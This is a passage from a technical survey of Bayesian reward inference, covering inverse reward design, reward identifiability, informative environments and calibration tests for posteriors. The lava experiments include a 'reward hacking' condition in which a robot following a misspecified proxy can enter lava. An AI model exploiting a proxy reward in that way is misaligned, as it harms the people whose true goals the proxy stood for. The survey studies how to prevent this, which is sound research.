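2. Simulate a designer whose true rewards are θ′, and let y be the proxy she writes.
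3. Move to θ′ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at θ.

With f(w; θ) = exp(β θ · μ(w)) and equally likely proposals in both directions, the acceptance probability is

min{1, [P(θ′) f(w; θ′) / (P(θ) f(w; θ))] × [f(y; θ) / f(y; θ′)]}

An ordinary sampler would have Z(θ)/Z(θ′) in place of the last ratio. The simulated proxy supplies an estimate of it, because the average of f(y; θ)/f(y; θ′) over designers with rewards θ′ is

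Σ_y [f(y; θ′) / Z(θ′)] × [f(y; θ) / f(y; θ′)] = Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

This sampler is exact because each move amounts to a swap. Before the move, θ accounts for the real proxy and θ′ for the simulated one, and after it they have changed places. In the ratio of the two joint probabilities, Z(θ) and Z(θ′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel for every y and not only on average. This matters because an unbiased estimate inside an acceptance probability doesn't by itself make a sampler exact.

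We can check this with the lawn example. When the sampler is at "grass doesn't matter" and proposes "grass matters", it always accepts, because the ratio is at least 1 for every simulated proxy. For the reverse move, it simulates a designer who doesn't care about grass. With probability 0.035 she sends the robot round the lawn, and the sampler accepts. With probability 0.259 she has the robot cut the corner, and the sampler accepts 5% of the time. Otherwise it almost never accepts. The overall acceptance rate for the reverse move is 0.048, so the sampler spends 0.048 times as long at "grass doesn't matter" as at "grass matters". This again gives a probability of 0.95 that grass matters.

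The cancellation works only if y comes from exactly the distribution f(y; θ′)/Z(θ′). If the observer instead picked y uniformly from the three proxies, the sampler would settle at 0.74. But drawing exactly from the designer model is hard for the same reason Z is hard to compute. If the observer listed the probabilities of all the proxies, she would already have Z(θ′) and wouldn't need the algorithm.

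Rejection sampling can avoid the list. The observer picks a random proxy y, plans with it, and keeps y with probability exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much true reward the robot forgoes by following y instead of θ′. The kept proxies are exact draws. In the lawn example, getting one takes about two attempts. But if nearly all proxies have a loss of 10 and β is 1, each step of the sampler takes around 22,000 planner runs.

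*Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2026), a review, reports that exact draws are impossible or computationally impractical for most models of interest. It also covers double Metropolis–Hastings, which replaces the exact draw with the last state of a short MCMC run over y. In IRD, each step of that inner run would need another planner run, and stopping the inner run early would bias the posterior. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) adds that the exchange algorithm can mix poorly on some models even with exact draws. These difficulties help explain why the IRD methods below use small sets of proxies or approximate the normalizing constant.

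### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid worlds in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off grass and out of lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava when it optimized the proxy reward as written and when it used an IRD posterior computed with each of the two approximations.

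They created four versions of the problem:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the proxy's weight on lava had no effect in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors agree about every terrain in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy comes from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells.
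- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labels each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy assigns a reward to each label.

In the side-effects version, the training map contains no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every μ(w). The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, and the weight varies widely between sampled values of θ. The robot must take this variation into account when it plans, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a set of values θᵢ from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Maximising the expected reward would ignore the variation, because it gives the same result as planning with the posterior mean.

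They compared two versions of this rule in a preliminary experiment. One finds the θᵢ that is worst for a whole path, and the other finds the worst θᵢ separately at each step:

whole path: maximise min_i θᵢ · φ(ξ)

each step: maximise Σₜ min_i θᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Taking the minimum at each step is more cautious than taking it over the whole path, and it avoided the lava much more reliably. They suggest this is because the number of samples was limited. The stepwise rule works if one sample gives lava a low reward and another gives a different unknown terrain a low reward, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single sample that gives all of them low rewards.

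A worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose action A beats action B by 3 points under one sample and loses by 1 under another. If the robot scores B as zero under both samples, the worst case for A is −1 and it chooses B. If it scores A as zero, the worst case for B is −3 and it chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, and a measure of the reward available on all paths. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps still allowed paths much like those in training.

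In the main experiment, the IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot. The results for raw observations were similar to those with explicit terrain features, even though the designer had never defined a feature for lava. Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier must give each lava cell one of the three familiar labels, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as the target.

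The comparison changes two things, because the literal robot has neither a posterior nor a cautious planner. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if a robot just avoided any terrain missing from its training map. The researchers chose the planner using two of the four versions of the problem. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score on their measure. They acknowledge that a worst-case planner also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold, when they are unfamiliar.

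### One proxy per environment

A designer normally has to find one reward function that works in several training environments, and fixing the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate proxy for each. If she chooses the proxies independently given the true rewards, their likelihoods multiply:

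P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(θ) ∏ᵢ exp(β θ · μᵢ(wᵢ)) / Zᵢ(θ)

Each environment has its own constant, so sampling 100 proxies to estimate each of five constants takes 500 planner runs. Ratner and colleagues estimated the constants this way and sampled θ with MCMC. Their robot then planned with the posterior mean.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing a single one for all of them. The resulting rewards had 70% less regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on them in new environments. Part of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so they also applied IRD to the single reward functions. This reduced the regret, but separate design was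 still significantly better.

In further tests on a wider range of grid worlds, the average gains were smaller, at 26% in time and 44% in regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When all five were present, each separate problem was about as hard as the joint one. In all these studies, people saw the path that the robot should take and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas real designers also have to decide what they want.

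### Smaller queries and better environments

Even a perfect designer reveals only which behaviour is best in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that buys flights. If a cheap daytime flight without stops is available, the designer's proxy will select it whether or not she minds flying overnight. To learn more, the assistant can ask her to choose between a proxy that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

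A small query also makes the normalizing constant Z(θ) tractable. If the designer can choose from only five proxies, Z(θ) has five terms. Mindermann and colleagues drew a pool of 100 proxies at the start, computed the behaviour of each one, and stored the results. After that, choosing queries and updating the posterior required no planning.

Their method chooses the query with the largest expected information gain:

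H(answer) − E_θ[H(answer | θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours queries whose answer is hard to predict, and the second rules out those where this is only because the designer would be unsure. There are 75 million ways to choose five proxies from 100, so the method builds the query one proxy at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. This worked as well as the best of 10,000 random queries.

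In tests on flight shopping and grid navigation, small queries, even random ones, led to lower regret than choices from the full set after as few as five questions. The full set was better for the first question because it identifies the best behaviour immediately. Queries about linear proxies could also reveal non-linear true rewards, because the inference depends only on the behaviour each proxy produces. But the answers came from a simulated designer who followed exactly the softmax model that the inference assumed.

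No query can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so the lava problem remains. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore lets the robot suggest the designer's next environment, choosing the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. This requires planning for every sampled θ in every candidate environment, which is 100,000 planner runs for 1,000 samples and 100 environments. He and Dragan made this feasible with a simple driving simulator that could plan many paths in parallel.

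Fourteen robotics experts used the system to design rewards for a car changing lanes. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when they worked on environments the system suggested than when they worked on random ones or those with the most traffic nearby. Some of the suggested environments exposed near misses that broke none of the seven predefined rules. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses the same query in a batch of environments and introduces new features in later batches. With simulated answers, this method identified the true rewards after 10 to 30 updates when all features were present from the start, and after about 40 when they appeared gradually.

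### Combining several kinds of feedback

A person can also give feedback by comparing two paths, demonstrating a task, rating a path, or stopping a robot that is doing badly. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from all four kinds of feedback, using a separate likelihood for each. Comparisons and demonstrations follow softmax rules. A rating depends on which of several intervals the path's total reward, plus noise, falls into. The probability of a stop rises with the reward that the robot has recently lost through bad actions.

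Baur and colleagues extend AVRIL, the variational method of Chan and van der Schaar. One network, the encoder, takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and variance for the reward. Another estimates the Q-values. Training maximises

Σ_m E[log P(D_m | R, Q)] − λ₁ KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)) + λ₂ A(R, Q)

D_m is the feedback of type m, and the expectation is over rewards R drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The KL term keeps this distribution close to the prior, and A measures how well the rewards and Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation. Each likelihood normalises over a few options, such as two paths or five ratings, so it needs no sum over proxies. The Q-network replaces the planner. On three grid worlds, training took about 5 seconds and MCMC about 155.

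The table shows the true reward collected by policies trained on the inferred rewards. A random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true rewards scores 100. In the first comparison, each type of feedback has a fixed number of examples, so using all four types also means using more data. In the second, the total number of examples is the same however many types are used.

| Task | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
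|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Sparse grid | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Trap grid | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 112 |

With the additional data, combining all four types was best on every grid. With equal totals, it was no better than the best single type on the cliff grid and clearly worse on the other two. Much of the gain therefore came from having more examples. Some pairs did better, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99 on the cliff grid and 88 on the sparse one even with equal totals.

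Combining feedback types also gave some protection against bad data. On the cliff and sparse grids, a model trained on all four types kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were much noisier than it assumed, or when the supervisor intervened less often. When the demonstrations were much noisier than assumed, it kept only 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid. All the feedback was simulated, and these scores don't show whether the posterior has the right width. It may be too narrow, because MAVRL, like AVRIL, uses a single estimate of the Q-values, which made AVRIL's posteriors too narrow.

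Baur and colleagues say their method can use any kind of feedback that has a likelihood. A designer's proxy has a likelihood, but including it would bring back Z(θ), which requires a planner run for every possible proxy, unless the designer chose from a short list.

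## What the data cannot reveal about rewards

Even unlimited data may leave several reward functions equally plausible. This can happen because different rewards lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours leave the same record, as Alice's forest and coast trips do. Recording the whole path would remove only the second source of ambiguity.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

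Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every Q-value by c. The best action in each state stays the same, so an optimal agent behaves as before.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. The shaped reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra discounted rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

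Σₜ γᵗ [γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state contributes twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two contributions cancel. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the episode ends at sₙ, and it shrinks to zero if the path never ends. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every path from s₀. The agent can't choose where it starts, so its ranking of the paths stays the same.

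For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the forest and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 points for entering the forest, subtracts 1 for each further step inside it, and subtracts 10 for leaving. An agent that enters, takes one step inside and then leaves gets a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0 from shaping. The two reward functions represent very different preferences about the forest, but no observation of an optimal agent could distinguish them.

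*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies exactly which changes to the rewards would go undetected with each kind of data. If the agent is optimal, these include scaling, shaping and making any rejected action less rewarding, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. If Alice gets no pleasure from the sea and takes the direct road every day, her pleasure in the forest, F, could be any number below 1.

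An agent that chooses by softmax reveals more. With β = 2, Alice would take the forest road on 11% of days if F were 0 and on 42% of days if F were 0.9, so the frequency of her apparent mistakes is evidence about F. If β is known, softmax choices also reveal the scale of the rewards, because doubling the rewards makes the choices more consistent. Doubling β has the same effect, so an observer who doesn't know β learns only the product of β and the rewards. Shaping remains undetectable even when β is known, because it subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s and the softmax depends only on differences between Q-values. The extra information is only as reliable as the softmax model, and Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely follow it exactly.

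Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. Their agent earns a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random, which again leads to a form of softmax. If its policy is π, the possible rewards are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here v can be any function of the state. It is the agent's value function, the expected total of its future rewards and bonuses. The policy contains no information about v. On a grid with 81 cells and four actions, the reward function has 324 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 243 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. That leaves 81 numbers undetermined, which are the values of v in the 81 cells.

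A model with a few reward parameters excludes most of these alternatives in advance. No combination of F and S, for instance, can represent a bonus for entering the forest and a penalty for leaving it. The posterior over F and S may then be narrow, but part of that precision comes from the choice of model.

### When the ambiguity matters

If the observer only wants to predict or reproduce optimal behaviour in the same environment, she can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The choice between these functions matters when the environment changes. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the rate. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of a lower one. Two reward functions that imply the same behaviour under the old tax could imply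 different behaviour under the new one.

Shaping is harmless here as long as the discount factor stays the same, because it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Other changes to the reward function can matter when the transition probabilities change. Suppose a step leads into a swamp half the time and onto a road otherwise. A reward of −1 in both cases has the same expected value as −2 for the swamp and 0 for the road, so the agent's behaviour can't distinguish them. If someone then builds a bridge that always leads to the road, the step is worth −1 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give any expected value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state, so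 a model without that dependence avoids the problem by assumption.

### Behaviours that leave the same record

An observer who has only a summary faces all this ambiguity, because a summary can't contain information that the path lacks. The summary function σ adds more. For example, she could learn from a single recorded route whether Alice likes only the forest or only the sea, but not from any number of recorded durations.

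The grid world of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski gives a less extreme case. In an example they describe as representative, with two kinds of terrain, the trip lengths determined the ratio of the two penalties well but left their scale uncertain. This appears as a long ridge when the likelihood is plotted with one penalty on each axis. The exact likelihood, the Monte Carlo estimate and ABC all produced the ridge, so it isn't caused by the tolerance ABC uses to compare simulations with the data.

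A small calculation suggests why the ridge appears. Each step reduces the reward by 0.05, and the true penalties for the two terrains are 0.33 and 0.67. Suppose an agent can either cross one cell of the worse terrain or take a route that is two steps longer and crosses one cell of the milder terrain.

| Penalties | Extra cost of the short route | Extra cost of the long route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
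| 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 | long |
| both halved | 0.34 | 0.27 | long |
| swapped | 0.33 | 0.77 | short |

Halving both penalties leaves the trip length unchanged, while swapping them shortens the trip by two steps.

The scale is partly identifiable in this model because Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fixed the step cost and the reward for reaching the goal, which serve as a unit of measurement. If both penalties were small enough, the agent would stop making detours and its trips would get shorter. Ignoring discounting, it would go six steps out of its way to avoid a penalty of 0.33, but only two to avoid half that penalty, since detours on a grid add an even number of steps. The data therefore contain information about scale only if the map offers detours of the right lengths. If the step cost and the goal reward were unknown too, scaling everything together would not change the agent's behavior,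 and the observer would have to fix one of them by convention.

### Point estimates on ridges and between peaks

All points on a perfectly flat ridge are equally high, so in practice simulation noise and small errors in the surrogate decide which one comes out highest, and a second run of the same analysis may report quite different rewards. The mean is more stable, but its position depends on the range of values the observer considered. For example, one penalty might be twice the other along a ridge of constant height and width. If neither penalty can exceed 1, the ridge ends at (0.5, 1) and its mean is (0.25, 0.5). If the limit is 2, the mean moves to (0.5, 1), although the data are the same.

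The posterior mean can also fit the data badly. Suppose the observer knows that Alice likes exactly one kind of scenery, and that it is worth 1.5 to her. Then (F, S) is either (1.5, 0) or (0, 1.5). In either case, one scenic road is worth −1.5 to Alice and the direct road −2, so she takes that scenic road, and a 30-minute commute has probability 0.9. The posterior mean is (0.75, 0.75). Someone with those preferences would value both scenic roads at −2.25 and take the direct one, so a 30-minute commute would have probability only 0.1.

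A curved ridge causes the same problem, because its mean lies off the ridge. It is more informative to report what the data determine, such as the ratio of two penalties and its uncertainty, and to give the range of possible scales separately.

### Where the prior decides

For any two values of θ, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is the ratio of their prior probabilities times the ratio of their likelihoods. If every possible record has the same probability under both values, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio however many records are observed.

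More generally, suppose θ has a part u that affects the distribution of the records and a part v that doesn't. Then

P(u, v | D) = P(u | D) P(v | u)

The data update the distribution of u, but the distribution of v given u still comes from the prior. The overall distribution of v can still change if v depends on u in the prior. For Alice, u is whether she likes any scenery, and v is which kind. Long commutes show that she likes some scenery, which raises the probability that she likes the forest. An observer who saw only that increase might wrongly think that more commutes would reveal which kind she likes.

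Repeating the analysis with a different prior exposes the mistake. Prior A gives each of the four cases a probability of 0.25. Prior B gives 0.5 to neither, 0.3 to only the forest, 0.1 to only the sea and 0.1 to both.

| 30-minute commutes observed | Likes neither, prior A | Likes neither, prior B | Likes the forest, prior A | Likes the forest, prior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
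| 1 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

After five commutes, the posteriors from both priors make it almost certain that Alice likes some scenery. They still differ about the forest, by slightly more than the priors did, and further commutes won't make them converge.

This check needs no new planner runs. The observer can reuse her posterior samples and weight each one by its new prior probability divided by its old one, as long as the old prior covered the relevant region. The new prior has to differ in the direction she is worried about. If she changed only the probability that Alice likes neither forest nor sea, the balance between the two would stay the same and she would not detect the problem. On a nearly flat ridge, the prior's influence eventually fades, but that may take far more data than she has.

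### Changing the record or the environment

If the forest and coast roads have different lengths, the observer could distinguish a love of the forest from a love of the sea by reading the car's odometer. A single trip would then rule out one of the two preferences. Ruling out that Alice likes both takes longer, because someone who likes both would choose the forest road half the time. If Alice takes the forest road on all of five trips, the probability that she likes only the forest is 0.97. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski don't offer a general rule for which summaries are sufficient, and recommend expert judgement or experiments. In the menu study, for instance, recording whether the target was present helped to separate memory from selection delay.

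If the observer can't change the record, she may be able to change the environment. The table shows how long Alice's trip takes without traffic delays when one of the roads is closed.

| Alice likes | All roads open | Coast road closed | Forest road closed | Direct road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| only the forest | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| only the sea | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
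| both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Closing the coast road for a while and then the forest road gives each preference a different pattern of durations, so an observer can tell the preferences apart from durations alone. Closing the direct road does not help an observer who records only durations, but it would help one who could see the route. How informative an environment is therefore depends on the summary function. The observer also has to simulate any side effects of the closure, such as extra traffic on the roads that remain open.

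Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for observers who know the agent's whole policy. A policy reflects immediate rewards and the value of future states together, and changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor helps to separate them. In one environment, an alternative reward function can differ from the true one by w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) for any function w. To fit the agent's behaviour in a second environment as well, the same difference must satisfy

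w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the reward differently in each environment can give the same result. With 81 cells and four actions, there are 324 equations for 162 unknowns. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the only solutions make the difference a constant. The two policies then determine the rewards up to that constant.

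In Cao and colleagues' setting, where the agent acts forever, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on behaviour. In a trip that ends on arrival, the constant would add up over more steps on a longer route, so it could change which route the agent takes. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. If they can also depend on the next state, the observer cannot detect shaping, however many environments with the same discount factor they try.

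Two environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the theorem but be of little practical use, because the equations are then almost redundant and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the rewards. Cao and colleagues suggest checking for this problem with the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system, which should not be too large. They use the second smallest because the constant solutions always make the smallest one zero.

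### Choosing informative environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. If she can set any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to learn the rewards as fully as is theoretically possible. If she has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step is close to optimal. Cao and colleagues point out that this approach leaves the scale of the rewards unknown, because the agents don't make the random choices that would reveal it.

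With Bayesian experimental design, the observer can score each option by its expected information gain before she collects any data. Mindermann and colleagues used this score to choose questions for reward designers. If Alice's four cases have equal prior probabilities, the expected gain from one commute is 0.66 bits with all roads open, 0.77 bits with the coast road closed, and zero with the direct road closed. Once the observer is sure that Alice likes some scenery, the expected gain from another commute with all roads open is also zero, but it is still 0.73 bits with the coast road closed.

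*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to planning experiments. A simulated participant faces a tree of hidden rewards, loses one point for each reward she uncovers, and then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The experimenter knows the rewards and infers how many steps ahead the participant plans and, in some tests, how many uncovered rewards she can remember.

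The expected information gain depended heavily on the depth of the tree. With three possible planning horizons and a tree two levels deep, the gain was practically zero, and the most probable horizon was correct a third of the time, no better than guessing. The gain increased with every added level, and with six levels the most probable horizon was correct 72% of the time.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that no environment is best for every purpose. When they inferred horizon and memory together, the five-level tree had the highest expected information gain, but the four-level tree identified the correct combination more often (100% vs. 83%). This difference could be noise, because all the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of one sixth, which suggests a single dataset for each of the six combinations. In their separate simulations to estimate the information gain, the five-level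 tree was more accurate (88% vs. 80%). The conclusion is more convincing when participants' effort counts, because trees with three or four levels gave the most information per click.

They also report that the two-level tree identified every participant with the shortest horizon and the smaller memory, and suggest that small environments reveal simple strategies well. But the posterior for this tree was almost flat, and its accuracy over all six combinations was one sixth. A program that always breaks ties by reporting the first combination on its list would produce the same pattern.

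Scoring environments takes a lot of computation because each score averages over many simulated datasets, and each dataset needs its own posterior. Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the scores, and in the joint test it ranked the environments in the same order as the full calculation. The simple rule of preferring the largest tree also gave that order, a result they attribute to the small range of designs they tried. For reward inference, such a network wouldn't remove the many planner runs that He and Dragan's search required, because training it still requires simulated behaviour.

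## Testing whether the posterior can be trusted

A posterior over rewards can be wrong for two reasons. The computed posterior may differ from the one the simulator implies, for example because a surrogate is too smooth or a network was trained on too few simulations. Or the simulator may model the agent incorrectly, in which case even an exact computation gives a wrong answer. A posterior that is wide because several rewards explain the data equally well is not wrong in either way.

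The observer can check for computational errors using simulated data alone, because she knows the rewards that generated each record. She needs real data to find out whether the simulator is wrong, and the records she already has are sometimes not enough.

### Ranks and coverage

Talts and colleagues introduced the standard test for computational errors in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It has five steps:

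1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Run the planner and the simulator to produce a record x.
3. Infer a posterior from x as if it were real, and draw L samples from it.
4. Count how many of the samples lie below the true θ. This count is the rank, a number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the true θ is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 ranks among the L samples. This is because the true θ behind each record is in effect a draw from that record's true posterior, as with the pairs that train a posterior network, and the L samples come from the same distribution. When there are several parameters, the observer ranks each one separately or ranks any single number computed from them.

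The same simulations also give the expected coverage, which is how often the 90% region of the posterior contains the true θ. Suppose the true posterior over the penalty for crossing a swamp is a bell curve with the same width for every record. The table shows the results the tests would give for a network that reproduces this curve and for three that don't.

| Network's posterior | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth of ranks | Highest tenth of ranks | Coverage of 90% region |
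|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| half as wide | 26% | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| twice as wide | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| half a standard deviation too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | 86% |

An overconfident posterior makes the rank histogram ∪-shaped, because the true value often lies above or below most of the samples. A posterior that is too wide makes it ∩-shaped. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) uses these shapes to diagnose errors in spatial models. A shifted posterior makes the ranks lopsided but lowers coverage only from 90% to 86%, so it is easier to spot in the ranks.

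If the posterior is correct, each tenth of the rank range should contain about 100 of the ranks from 1,000 repetitions, and the count will fall between roughly 76 and 124 in 99% of cases. The network with the half-width posterior would put about 260 in each outer tenth, far outside that range.

For an amortised network, these tests need only fresh simulated pairs. Rejection ABC can reuse its simulations by treating each stored dataset in turn as the real one. Surrogate methods are harder to test because each search selects planner runs for one particular record, so every repetition needs new runs. On a 9 × 9 grid with 200 planner runs per analysis, 1,000 repetitions would take 200,000 runs. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's 30 repetitions on their grid world can't replace this test because they all used the same true rewards, and a correct posterior is calibrated only on average over the prior.

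### Evidence of overconfidence

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured expected coverage for seven inference methods on seven problems. For each posterior, they found the smallest region that contained the desired probability and checked whether the true θ was inside. The methods were neural posterior and ratio estimation, sequential versions of both, sequential likelihood estimation, rejection ABC and sequential ABC. The problems included an artificial one with a complicated posterior, a queue, the spread of an infection, and gravitational waves. They varied the networks' settings widely, and the experiments took months of computing.

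All seven methods could produce regions that were too small, so none of them is safe by design. Errors in the simulators could not have caused this, because the test data came from the same simulators as the training data. We can't infer from these results how often overconfidence would occur in reward inference, since none of the seven problems involves a planner.

Earlier comparisons of methods mostly measured how far an approximation was from the true posterior. Hermans and colleagues show that this can hide overconfidence. They construct two approximations, one too narrow and one too wide, that a classifier can distinguish from the true posterior equally well. Both get the same score on the usual measure, although only the narrow one leads a scientist to reject plausible values. They argue that methods should prefer a posterior that is too wide to one that is too narrow. In reward inference,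 whether that is the right choice depends on the application. A robot that plans for the worst reward function in its posterior, like the one in the lava experiments, can become overly cautious if the posterior is too wide.

To reduce overconfidence, Hermans and colleagues train several networks and average their posteriors. If the networks are overconfident in different places, the averaged posterior is wider than the individual ones. In the paper's experiments, the ensemble had higher coverage on average than a single network.

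Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, describes two further remedies. The first, balancing, began as a change to the training of ratio estimators. If d is the classifier's output for a pair, the best possible classifier satisfies

(average d over matched pairs) + (average d over shuffled pairs) = 1

The left side is the sum of d × [P(θ, x) + P(θ) P(x)] over all pairs. For the best classifier, each term equals P(θ, x), and these probabilities add up to 1. Balancing adds a penalty to the training loss when the two averages don't add up to 1. Delaunoy found that balanced estimators were often close to calibrated or underconfident.

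His second remedy is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its posterior averages over many plausible networks, so it stays wide where the training data don't determine the answer. This works with few simulations, which is useful when every simulation needs a planner run.

An observer can also correct a ratio estimator after training. If only 70% of the pairs with an output of 0.8 are matched, she replaces 0.8 with 0.7. In their 2026 review, Dax and colleagues note that this kind of correction makes the confidence regions more reliable even if the ratio is inaccurate, but the regions may then rule out fewer wrong values.

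### Why average calibration is not enough

A network that always returned the prior, whatever the record, would pass every calibration test. If it always gave a probability of 0.25 that Alice likes neither kind of scenery, it would be right on average, because she likes neither in a quarter of the simulations. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both calibration and how much the posterior improves on the prior.

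Errors for different records can also cancel in the overall coverage. Suppose a network's 90% regions contain the truth 95% of the time for ordinary commuters, who make up nine tenths of the simulations, and 45% of the time for unusual ones. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9, exactly as it should be. But if the one real commuter being studied is unusual, the region has a 55% chance of missing the truth.

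Testing parameters one at a time misses errors in how they vary together. A network could get the separate distributions of two terrain penalties right but miss a ridge in their joint distribution. The observer can catch this by also ranking the ratio of the two penalties.

To check the posterior for a particular record, she can train a classifier to distinguish two sets of pairs. One contains simulated records with their true θ, and the other contains the same records with a θ drawn from the network's posterior. If the classifier can tell the sets apart, the posterior is wrong for some records, and the classifier's output for a given record shows whether it is wrong for that one. For example, the classifier would quickly detect the network that returns the prior, because only the second set would pair 20-minute commutes with a love of the forest.

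If she can compute the likelihood, as she can with the first-passage recursion on a grid, there is a stronger check. She draws samples θᵢ from the network's posterior q and gives each one the weight

wᵢ = P(θᵢ) P(x | θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x)

Equal weights would mean that q is proportional to the true posterior at every sampled point. The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², measures how close the weights are to equal. If q is a bell curve twice as wide as it should be, the effective sample size is about 66% of the number of samples. If q is half as wide as it should be, a few samples far from the centre get enormous weights and the result never stabilizes. Dax and colleagues consider a high effective sample size one of the strongest checks available. The weights also correct the posterior, because the weighted samples follow the true one, but each weight requires a planner run.

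### How a wrong model becomes certain

None of these tests can reveal that the simulator is wrong, because they use the simulator to generate their data. More real data doesn't help either. Suppose the real records are independent and come from a distribution g, and let P_θ be the distribution that the simulator produces for θ. After n records, the log of the posterior odds between two values is approximately

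log [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] + n [KL(g ‖ P_θ₂) − KL(g ‖ P_θ₁)]

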